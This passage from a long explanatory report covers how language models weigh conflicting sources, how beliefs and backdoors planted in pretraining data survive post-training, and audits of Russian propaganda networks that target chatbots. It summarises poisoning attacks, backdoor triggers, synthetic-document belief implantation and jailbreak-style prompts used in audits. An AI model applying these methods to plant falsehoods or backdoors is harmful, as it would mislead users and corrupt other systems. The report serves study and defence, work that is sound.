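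A chatbot that searches the web can have two contradictory pages in its input, along with the names of their publishers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters handle such conflicts. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, organisation or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the model's probabilities for the two versions changed when they added an invented source to each table.

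Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set a government source against social media users, the least trusted group, in three ways:

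| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Repetition swayed the models more than the number of sources did, even though two separate users are better evidence than one user who repeats himself. A second copy of the text had a large effect even when it added no new source, while adding a second source had little effect unless the text was also repeated. In both settings with two copies, every model came to prefer the social media version.

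Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2. The only sources used in training were newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

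Models that prefer governments and newspapers don't necessarily prefer accurate sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether 13 models changed their answers more for reliable news sites, using 132 real sites with independent reliability ratings. In nearly 670,000 trials, the researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three.

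A site's reliability hardly affected how much the models changed in response to its claims. When two sites made the same claim, a model changed more in response to the more reliable one 51–52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The size of the change was barely correlated with a site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Telling two of the models that a web search had verified the source's statement made no real difference.

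Part of the problem was that the models made little use of their ability to judge reliability. When asked to rate the sites, they gave scores that correlated at 0.41 with the independent ratings. But they mostly didn't take reliability into account unless they had to give a rating before answering. Even then, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the independent ones.

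Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was plausible and at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it. GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study, kept its correct answers 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But size and age made no difference to how well the models distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model spot an implausible figure, while judging a source takes specific knowledge that models may not get from training.

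Schuster's finding of clear source preferences came from a different kind of test. Schuster's models chose between a government agency and an anonymous account, with nothing else to go on. Ashkinaze's models started with an answer of their own, and all the sources were news sites. Both studies found that popular sources have more influence, and together they suggest that models respond to signs of status and are poor at using a source's track record. A single rating per site is also a rough measure, since a site may be reliable on one subject and not on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes up that problem by giving invented informants identical track records and comparing how models apply them to natural and spiritual explanations.

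Models also often fail to mention that their sources conflict. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models web pages that disagreed on 100 contested questions. On average, about half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer barely changed this, and in one case made it slightly worse.

All these tests put text in the model's input, so they aren't direct evidence about pretraining. Schuster's models were given invented facts absent from their training data, and nothing Ashkinaze's models read changed their weights. A model could accept false search results too readily and still have learned accurate facts from a good corpus, or the reverse. The tests do matter for anyone who expects retrieval to correct a poisoned model, because a propagandist who fills a data void with near-identical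 pages may get them into the same search results, where repetition can outweigh a better source.

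## Whether a planted belief survives later training

Pretraining doesn't reliably keep a model from learning falsehoods, so a planted claim that appears often enough in the corpus will probably influence the pretrained model. But post-training before release may weaken that influence, even if the claim never appears in the post-training data, because models partly forget what they learned earlier as training continues.

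### What post-training leaves behind

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted beliefs survive later training. They pretrained versions of OLMo with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were planted. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first on example answers and then on preferences.

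Three of their attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was meant to change how the model answered 100 comparisons. Half of these compared rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual, and the planted answers were always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa.

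For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer for each side. The researchers planted 40 of them as short chats and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one. The researchers compared the success rate with that of a clean model.

After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the shift only in charts whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the net change affected at most a quarter of the answers. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model said no and gave invented areas for both states.

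The backdoors had more varied results. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts after post-training. The trigger for repeating the prompt worked better than a handcrafted attack on clean models, except in the smallest model. The attack on refusals failed, but this can't be attributed to post-training, because the models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before any safety training.

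Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack could persist when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, but they lowered the rate only for the gibberish backdoor. They tested planted beliefs only with 100 million poisoned tokens. If those tokens were split equally among the comparisons, each comparison got about a million, so each short chat must have appeared hundreds of times.

The researchers argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of that corpus. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the pretraining tokens for the later Olmo 3, so the same calculation gives 0.0026% for that model.

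Zhang and colleagues could give only examples of what their models did before post-training, because the planted text was written as chats. Their results show that some of the bias survives post-training, but not how much was removed. Graf and colleagues measured the bias before and after post-training, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each poisoned model learned to favour one company over another: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair, planted 40 and tested the models on the other 20. Post-training used only example answers, with no preference training.

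The score is the percentage of test items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table gives the difference in score, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training | Share that survived |
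|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the poison had about the same effect at every model size. Afterwards, the largest model favoured the planted company in 54.0% of cases, compared with 51.3% for its clean counterpart, a difference that a user would be unlikely to notice. The figures are somewhat noisy, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the bias than the largest one. A shift of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that any of the bias survived.

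Graf and colleagues tested three text formats because a developer could easily search for planted text that looks like a chat transcript. One labelled the speakers as user and assistant, another used only "Q" and "A", and the third had no labels and read like ordinary prose. Before post-training, all three produced shifts of 17 to 21 points. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, post-training reduced the shifts to 2.6 points for the transcripts and 2.2 for the questions and answers. In the same model, the unlabelled text, which is the hardest to filter out, left no measurable bias after post-training (−0.3 points).

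The runs also fit Souly's finding that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the corpus. Graf's team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a rate of 0.1% meant 2.6 million planted tokens for the smallest model and 52 million for the largest. They also tested rates of 0.01% and 0.001%. Across all model sizes, the shift before post-training rises fairly smoothly with the number of planted tokens, from 3 points at 26,000 tokens to 9.5 at 260,000 and about 15 at a million, then levels off at around 18 to 21. The number may matter more because few other pages compare the same two companies on the same points.

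### Why the two studies may differ

Zhang's models kept a measurable bias at sizes where Graf's results suggest little should remain. The difference may come from the example answers used in training. Graf's team used data from the recent Olmo 3 project, while Zhang's used older public collections of conversations, which may have changed the models less. Preference training can't explain the difference, since only Zhang's models went through it, and an extra stage should have removed more of the bias.

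The form of the planted text is another possible explanation. Zhang's team wrapped it in the chat formats of five existing models, so it looked much like the conversations in post-training. A model may be more likely to carry over an answer it learned in that format. Graf's result for unlabelled text in the largest model fits this explanation, though labels made no such difference in the smallest one.

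It is also unclear whether larger models generally lose more of the poison. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size in their belief attack. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models retained a backdoor better. The backdoor survived all of post-training, and the chance that it worked at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93% in one with 4 billion. Ordinary post-training data contains no examples of the trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore the trigger, but this doesn't explain the difference between model sizes.

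The two belief studies provide more evidence about brand preferences than about facts. All of Graf's comparisons and half of Zhang's were between companies or products. A false claim about Everest is contradicted by many accurate pages in pretraining, and perhaps by example answers that mention mountains, so it might fade faster than a preference for Boeing. Neither study tested this by tracking a false fact through post-training.

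### How deep an implanted belief can go

A small shift in probability doesn't show whether a model would act on a planted claim or defend it in an argument. Better evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, a method safety researchers use to change models' beliefs, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news stories and textbook chapters. It then planned individual documents, wrote them, and revised them for realism and consistency. The researchers trained a finished chatbot, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining data.

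The researchers tested the result with two kinds of multiple-choice question and an open question. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and had to work out which was more likely. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that a judge had upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package (she had struck it down), to blatant falsehoods, such as that the answer to a sum depends on where you are.

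As in Slocum's experiments, blatant falsehoods were the hardest to implant. When Wang's team taught them to three Claude models of increasing ability, the more capable models believed them about as much overall as the less capable ones. Training on false information could also override what the models already knew. After training on wrong information about dangerous subjects, a model almost always gave that information once the researchers had bypassed its refusals.

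Slocum and colleagues compared this method, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a prompt written to be as convincing as possible and with direct editing, which alters selected weights to change a single association. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief.

Training on documents affected tasks far removed from the original claim. After a model was trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the false temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the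 original topics, but still behaved differently in a test of gender bias.

Slocum's team then told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out the contradictions it led to. Except on some of the blatant falsehoods, the trained models usually kept defending the claim and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, citing details from the invented documents. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that, under repeated push-back, models abandoned beliefs supplied through the prompt more readily than beliefs trained in with documents. This was true even of a model they had trained to accept facts from its prompt.

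Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. They found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and the strength of the belief. In one case the reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but the model still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning, so longer reasoning mostly repeated it.

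The researchers also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on examples of other implanted claims, picked out most of the falsehoods. It missed all the implanted events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe a statement that the probe picks out. Their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

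These results show what someone with full control of training can do. Slocum's team normally implanted one claim at a time, and documents about it made up half of the training set. They mixed in ordinary web pages because a model trained without them kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Most importantly, they trained models that had already finished post-training. An outsider's text would be a tiny part of the corpus and would have to survive post-training, which removed most of the bias in Graf's larger models.

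### From one model to the next

Developers replace their chatbots every few months or years. A replacement trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits no beliefs directly from the old model, but it may learn the same falsehood again from the same pages. Because developers reuse old Common Crawl releases, text from a propaganda site that shut down years ago can still end up in a new model's training data.

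Correcting a page is more useful than deleting it because Dolma 3 keeps only the latest of several near-identical documents. A page with a corrected date should replace the earlier version in the corpus, but deleting the page adds no later version, so the earlier one can remain. Even a correction may come too late, since Wikipedia errors that volunteers fixed after March 2023 were still in Olmo 3's data.

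A new model can also learn from material that nobody intended as training data. Anthropic found that an early version of one of its models sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios its researchers had written for an earlier experiment, including the name of an invented chicken company. The scenarios were presumably in the model's training data.

Developers use older models to rewrite web pages and write exercises for training new ones, so a poisoned model could also pass its false belief to its successors through this text. It would need to repeat the mistake often, so a belief it expresses only occasionally is less likely to pass on this way.

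A model updated by continual pretraining starts with whatever the previous version had learned. Some of the poison's effect should fade, but in Chang's experiments forgetting slowed over time, so the rest could last through several updates. New accurate pages about the planted claim would speed up the correction. But a subject that few people write about may have no such pages, and even a few might not help much, because models are slow to learn about unfamiliar subjects.

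### Whether only retraining repairs a poisoned model

DFRLab argues that only retraining from scratch can remove a propaganda site's influence from a model's weights. Graf and colleagues write more cautiously that mitigation "may require retraining models from scratch", but they didn't test any repairs. In their experiments, post-training that wasn't designed to fix the bias still removed 86% of it from the largest model, which counts against DFRLab's claim.

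Retraining alone is also not enough, because the new model will be trained on the planted pages again unless the developer first finds them and removes them from the corpus. Removing a known site mostly means blocking its address, though copies may remain elsewhere. If the planted text is spread across thousands of comments on other people's websites, finding it could be harder than retraining the model.

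Larger models take more computing power to retrain. Graf's 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four servers, so repeating the run is manageable. A commercial model is far larger, and its developer would also have to repeat post-training and safety testing.

A targeted correction needs much less computing. A developer could use Slocum's method to teach a model the true version of a poisoned fact. Slocum's usual training set has 40,000 generated documents and as many web pages, which is roughly 40 million tokens if the pages are about as long as the documents. That is 1/250,000 of the training data for a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, and generating the documents cost at most $80. Wang and colleagues found that their generated documents taught models about real recent events at least as well as real web pages did.

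This gives good reason to expect that a developer can repair a known false belief without retraining. But none of these studies planted a false fact in pretraining and then corrected it with documents. The true version may also be harder to teach when it is less plausible than the false one, as with a surprising political event. Prompting and direct editing take less compute but look less promising, because Slocum's prompts failed under challenge and direct editing failed to produce coherent beliefs. Those trials implanted falsehoods, though, and it might be easier to restore a truth that the model had also read about.

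Correcting a planted belief can leave related false beliefs in place or change unrelated ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tracked how an implanted fact affected other beliefs. A 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs unchanged more reliably but didn't always update the related ones. A developer who corrects a false death toll would therefore also need to check what the model says about who was responsible and about a sample of unrelated facts.

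The old belief may also remain in the weights. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on removing knowledge from models, in which a small amount of further training often brought the knowledge back. A corrected falsehood could return in the same way, particularly if the developer continues pretraining on pages that still contain it. This matters little to most users if the model consistently gives the right answer, but it matters more to a developer who releases the weights for others to train further.

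The case for retraining is strongest when nobody knows what the attacker planted. A developer can't write corrective documents about an unknown claim, or search for a backdoor's trigger by asking ordinary questions. If a developer found a large propaganda archive in the corpus, they could test the model on the archive's main claims and correct the ones it had absorbed. But they could never be sure they had found them all, and retraining on a corpus without the archive would also deal with the claims nobody had thought to test.

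## What propaganda networks aimed at chatbots have achieved

Most of the public evidence on propaganda aimed at chatbots concerns the Pravda network, and it comes largely from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots about false claims and count how often the answers repeat them. The audits show that chatbots with web search sometimes pass on the network's stories. They are much weaker evidence that the network has changed what any model learned in training. In a laboratory, researchers know what they planted and can train a second model without it, but someone studying a real propaganda operation usually sees only a chatbot's answers and has to work out where each one came from.

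### Many articles, few readers

The network, also called Portal Kombat, began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

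The sites contain almost no original reporting. They translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators into dozens of languages and republish it on domains such as NATO.news-pravda.com. NewsGuard counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. The project considered this an underestimate because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

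Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard's report cites traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

The German public broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site in 2026. According to Centrum.cz's summary, the site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, including entirely invented stories and faked photographs, and 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. In June 2026 it published about 100 articles a day, far below its three-year average of more than 700.

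### Whether the operators meant to reach language models

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the operators probably want to influence AI models, because the sites publish so much for so few readers. Katharina Bews, the NDR journalist who analysed the German site, came to the same conclusion. But copying articles automatically takes little effort, so a tiny readership may only mean that the sites failed to attract people. The network also began seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders probably did not have chatbots in mind, though they may have adopted the aim later. Viginum found that the operators use search engine optimisation to raise their pages' position in search results, which would help them reach human readers as well as chatbots.

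In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues object that an operator who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. The network instead mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This counts against a carefully targeted campaign, but it doesn't rule out a crude attempt to influence models through sheer volume.

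The most quoted evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow and makes propaganda there. In January 2025 he told a Moscow round table that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He also complained that models had learned from Western media and called for training from a Russian perspective. Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, reports that a hack of Dougan's systems revealed who financed him and how much work he did for Russia. Dougan clearly wanted to influence models, but he is best known for his own fake news sites, and his speech doesn't establish what Shevchenko wanted.

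Leaked documents give better evidence about a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, which works for the Russian presidential administration and ran the Doppelgänger campaign. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* describes a plan, dated January 2026, for a German-language imitation of Wikipedia. The agency claimed to have more than 200,000 pages already and wanted to add about 500 hand-edited articles a month. It hoped that ChatGPT and similar systems would use the pages to answer questions in German. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, has little doubt that the documents are genuine. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, the leaked plans show that the agency also wanted to shape what AI systems would later "know" about the war and about NATO.

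At least one Kremlin contractor has set out to do what the American Sunlight Project suspected the Pravda network of doing. The contractor's plan shows what it offered its client, but gives little evidence of whether the project works. When DFRLab tested Llama, it found no trace of the contractor's Doppelgänger articles.

### Why two audits found 33% and 5%

In a March 2025 audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test seven weeks later and found a rate of 5%.

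| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, each used from Manchester and Bern |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three styles | 13 prompts, each entered in four sessions per city |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repetition | Stating the claim as fact, or repeating it with only a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
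| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The audits differ almost sevenfold on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, but much less on how often they linked to Pravda sites. Anyone can count links the same way, but a count of repeated claims depends heavily on how researchers question the chatbots and score the answers.

NewsGuard's three prompt styles imitate different users. An innocent user asks neutrally whether something happened. A user with a leading question assumes that it did, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned the platform, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. A malign user tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting around its safeguards.

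The 33% figure combines results from innocent, leading and malign prompts. In a hypothetical example, if chatbots repeated the claims in 5% of answers to innocent questions, 35% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malign ones, the average would be 33%, but someone who asked innocent questions would get a false answer only 5% of the time. Leading questions are a fair test, since people who have already heard a rumour often ask about it that way. Malign prompts mainly show how easily a propagandist can get a chatbot to write propaganda, which it might do even if the Pravda network had never existed.

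Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for combining answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do put outright rebuttals, which made up 48% of the answers, in a separate category. But they count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with "a caveat urging caution". Many careful answers about a recent, unconfirmed event would fit that description.

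The subjects of the prompts explain less of the gap between the two audits. Five of the 13 prompts in the later audit came from NewsGuard's report, and another five copied very specific details from Pravda articles. Only three concerned well-known claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. The choice of chatbots may matter more, because NewsGuard included several smaller services, and Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the later audit. By then, developers had also had seven weeks to react to NewsGuard's findings, and journalists had had time to publish corrections.

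Corrections can change a chatbot's answers quickly. An article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), describes an informal November 2025 retest of two NewsGuard questions, the one about Truth Social and another about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers. In NewsGuard's audit, six of the ten chatbots had repeated the first claim and four the second. Two questions are weak evidence, but one would expect this result if fact-checkers had filled a data void.

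NewsGuard does not seem to have published a reply to Alyukov and colleagues. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, NewsGuard had told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it wrote its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question, and had declined to release the full list of prompts. Without that list, nobody else can repeat the audit or calculate a separate rate for neutral questions.

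### What the data-void explanation leaves out

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, and their link counts support this explanation. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites were responses to the ten narrow prompts, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained such a link. Nearly all the links came from Copilot.

The false answers are harder to explain. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the claim, and most of the 21 came from Gemini, which hardly ever linked to the network. A shortage of good pages may still have caused these errors. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots simply made things up, because several of them gave the same false answer to the same prompt. That pattern would also appear if the models had all learned the claim in training, or if the wording of the prompt led them to agree. The researchers used the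 ordinary web versions of the chatbots, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

NewsGuard's figures have a similar gap. About 151 of the 450 chatbot answers it collected repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to Pravda articles, and some of those 56 were rebuttals that listed a Pravda page among their sources. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so the links understate how often the network's pages influenced an answer. But many of the false answers may have come from other sites, since the network copies claims that those sites publish too. When an Estonian journalist asked ChatGPT about Aivo Peterson, a Russian agent in Estonia, it repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, so blocking every Pravda domain would not have prevented those answers. Centrum.cz calls TASS the network's main source of content.

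A chatbot can also mislead without endorsing a false claim. Of the 30 answers in Alyukov's audit that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, a third treated the sites as one side in a set of "conflicting reports". In 2025, the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi put seven questions about Russian narratives to several chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% correctly and never openly endorsed propaganda, but presented established facts as a clash of viewpoints in 5–19% of cases. An audit that counts only answers that endorse false claims misses these cases.

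### Audits from 2026

NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, and the answers cited the Pravda network in two cases. That rate is close to the 8% in Alyukov's audit, but 30 questions are too few for the agreement to mean much.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine), a larger audit published by the British think tank Demos, received wide coverage in July. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting AI systems to find and cite a client's web pages. The audit examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sham human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force. The foundation is a separate operation from the Pravda network. The broadcaster Euronews reported on the audit in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

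Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French, collecting 3,000 answers. One claim was that Ukraine puts soldiers' corpses into meat products. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The first category is broader than Alyukov's because it includes answers that treat the claim as debatable.

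OpenAI replied that Demos had used a since-retired model that was available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral, the French developer, also distinguished the raw models in the study from its finished product. Most people use the finished products, so the 16.6% figure may not apply to what they see.

*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) attributes the results to retrieval and reports that the answers contained 437 different links to a group of sites that made one source look like many. This repetition may have swayed the models, as repetition did in Schuster's experiments.

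Demos also inferred from the sites' code that their owners had prepared them for AI systems, partly because 98% of the pages it checked let crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, however, a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and the pages where Demos and Euronews announced the findings have it too. The sites of Correctiv and Mimikama, which expose disinformation, also have it. The setting is therefore poor evidence of intent, but this doesn't affect the count of false answers.

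In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked chatbots for news from outlets under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions, while Meta AI refused. The result matters for enforcing sanctions. But the testers explicitly asked for these sources, as Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* notes, so the test doesn't show how often propaganda turns up in answers to ordinary questions.

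Web traffic gives a rough idea of ordinary use. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Самые популярные чат-боты пиарят сайты с российской пропагандой*. Claude supplied almost 10% of the visits that reached News Pravda through links, but the site has so few readers that this could be a small number of people. The figures also leave out people who read an answer without clicking, and include people who clicked a link in an answer that rebutted the propaganda.

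### Search results or weights

In its summary, NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages that they fetch. The next day, the Russian exile outlet Meduza ran the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard had encouraged this confusion between retrieved data and training data, because its full report also explains how propagandists could saturate training data.

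In some cases, the dates show that a chatbot must have retrieved a false article rather than learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 about the burning effigy, and NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in those two weeks. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a later case, in which NewsGuard found that Google's AI summary of search results presented an invented article from the French magazine *Le Point* as true three days after the forgery appeared.

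When a chatbot repeats an older claim, it's hard to tell whether the claim came from training data or a web search. NewsGuard's 15 claims dated from April 2022 to February 2025, so some models could have been trained on the earlier ones. A link in the answer doesn't prove that the chatbot retrieved the page, since a model can reproduce a web address from its training data or make one up. A chatbot with search available may also answer some questions without searching.

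Propaganda could also reach training data through sites more reputable than the ones that first published it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda articles as sources. DFRLab raised this route into training data as a possibility but did not show that a model had learned anything through it.

Auditors could separate the two causes by repeating their questions with search off. Bridgman and Owen (2026) show in *AI News Audit* that this is feasible on a large scale. They asked four major models about 2,267 Canadian news stories without web search, and all four knew a lot about current events. If reporting on Canadian politics reaches the weights, there is no obvious reason why propaganda written as news could not.

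A false answer with search off still isn't proof of poisoning, because a model may agree with whatever a question assumes. Researchers therefore need a control group of equally plausible false claims that nobody has published. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model accepts 14% of a network's claims and 11% of the control claims. It would have accepted 11% of the network's claims without any propaganda, so only the difference of 3 points could come from text it had read in training. The two groups must be matched for plausibility because models often favour a plausible falsehood before anyone trains them on it, as Slocum and colleagues found.

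Researchers could also turn search off and compare similar false claims invented before and after a model's training data ends. The later claims cannot be in the model's weights, so if it accepts them as often as the earlier ones, training probably did not make it more likely to accept the earlier ones. Another test would be to ask two successive versions of a model about the same claim, one trained before the claim spread and one after. The newer version will have been trained on fact-checks as well as propaganda, so this test measures their combined effect. It may even show that a well-publicised false claim makes a model more accurate on the subject.

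Testing models without post-training shows more directly what they learned in pretraining, because they have no safeguards or learned politeness to hide it. DFRLab could repeat its completion test on a newer model of this kind, using Pravda articles from 2025, and also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the false claim and the true one.

None of the audits of the Pravda network combines these checks. The network may have slightly influenced some models' weights, particularly on subjects that few other sites cover, and the audits would not have detected it. The audits do show that propagandists can get false stories into chatbots' answers within days through search.

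### Activists who plant errors

Some opponents of AI companies also publish corrupted text for crawlers to collect. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty material, such as code with subtle mistakes. Its organisers want to make models less useful in general rather than promote a particular false claim.

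No study seems to have measured an effect on a released model. The experiments on training data suggest that the project would be a poor way to change what a model states as fact. Krestnikov's models were less likely to learn scattered errors than errors that all followed one rule. Developers' tests of their training data would also be more likely to reveal a general loss of coding ability than one false belief about an obscure subject.

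## What happens when a government controls many of the sources

A government that controls its country's press can get text into a training corpus more easily than a propaganda network or a group of activists can. Waight and colleagues ran six studies, published together in *Nature* in May 2026, to test whether this control affects language models. Five concern China, where the researchers could trace some of the government's text, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

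### Official wording in an open corpus

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier analysis had linked to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

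To compare two documents, software listed every sequence of five words in each. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity score is

similarity = shared sequences / √(n₁ · n₂),

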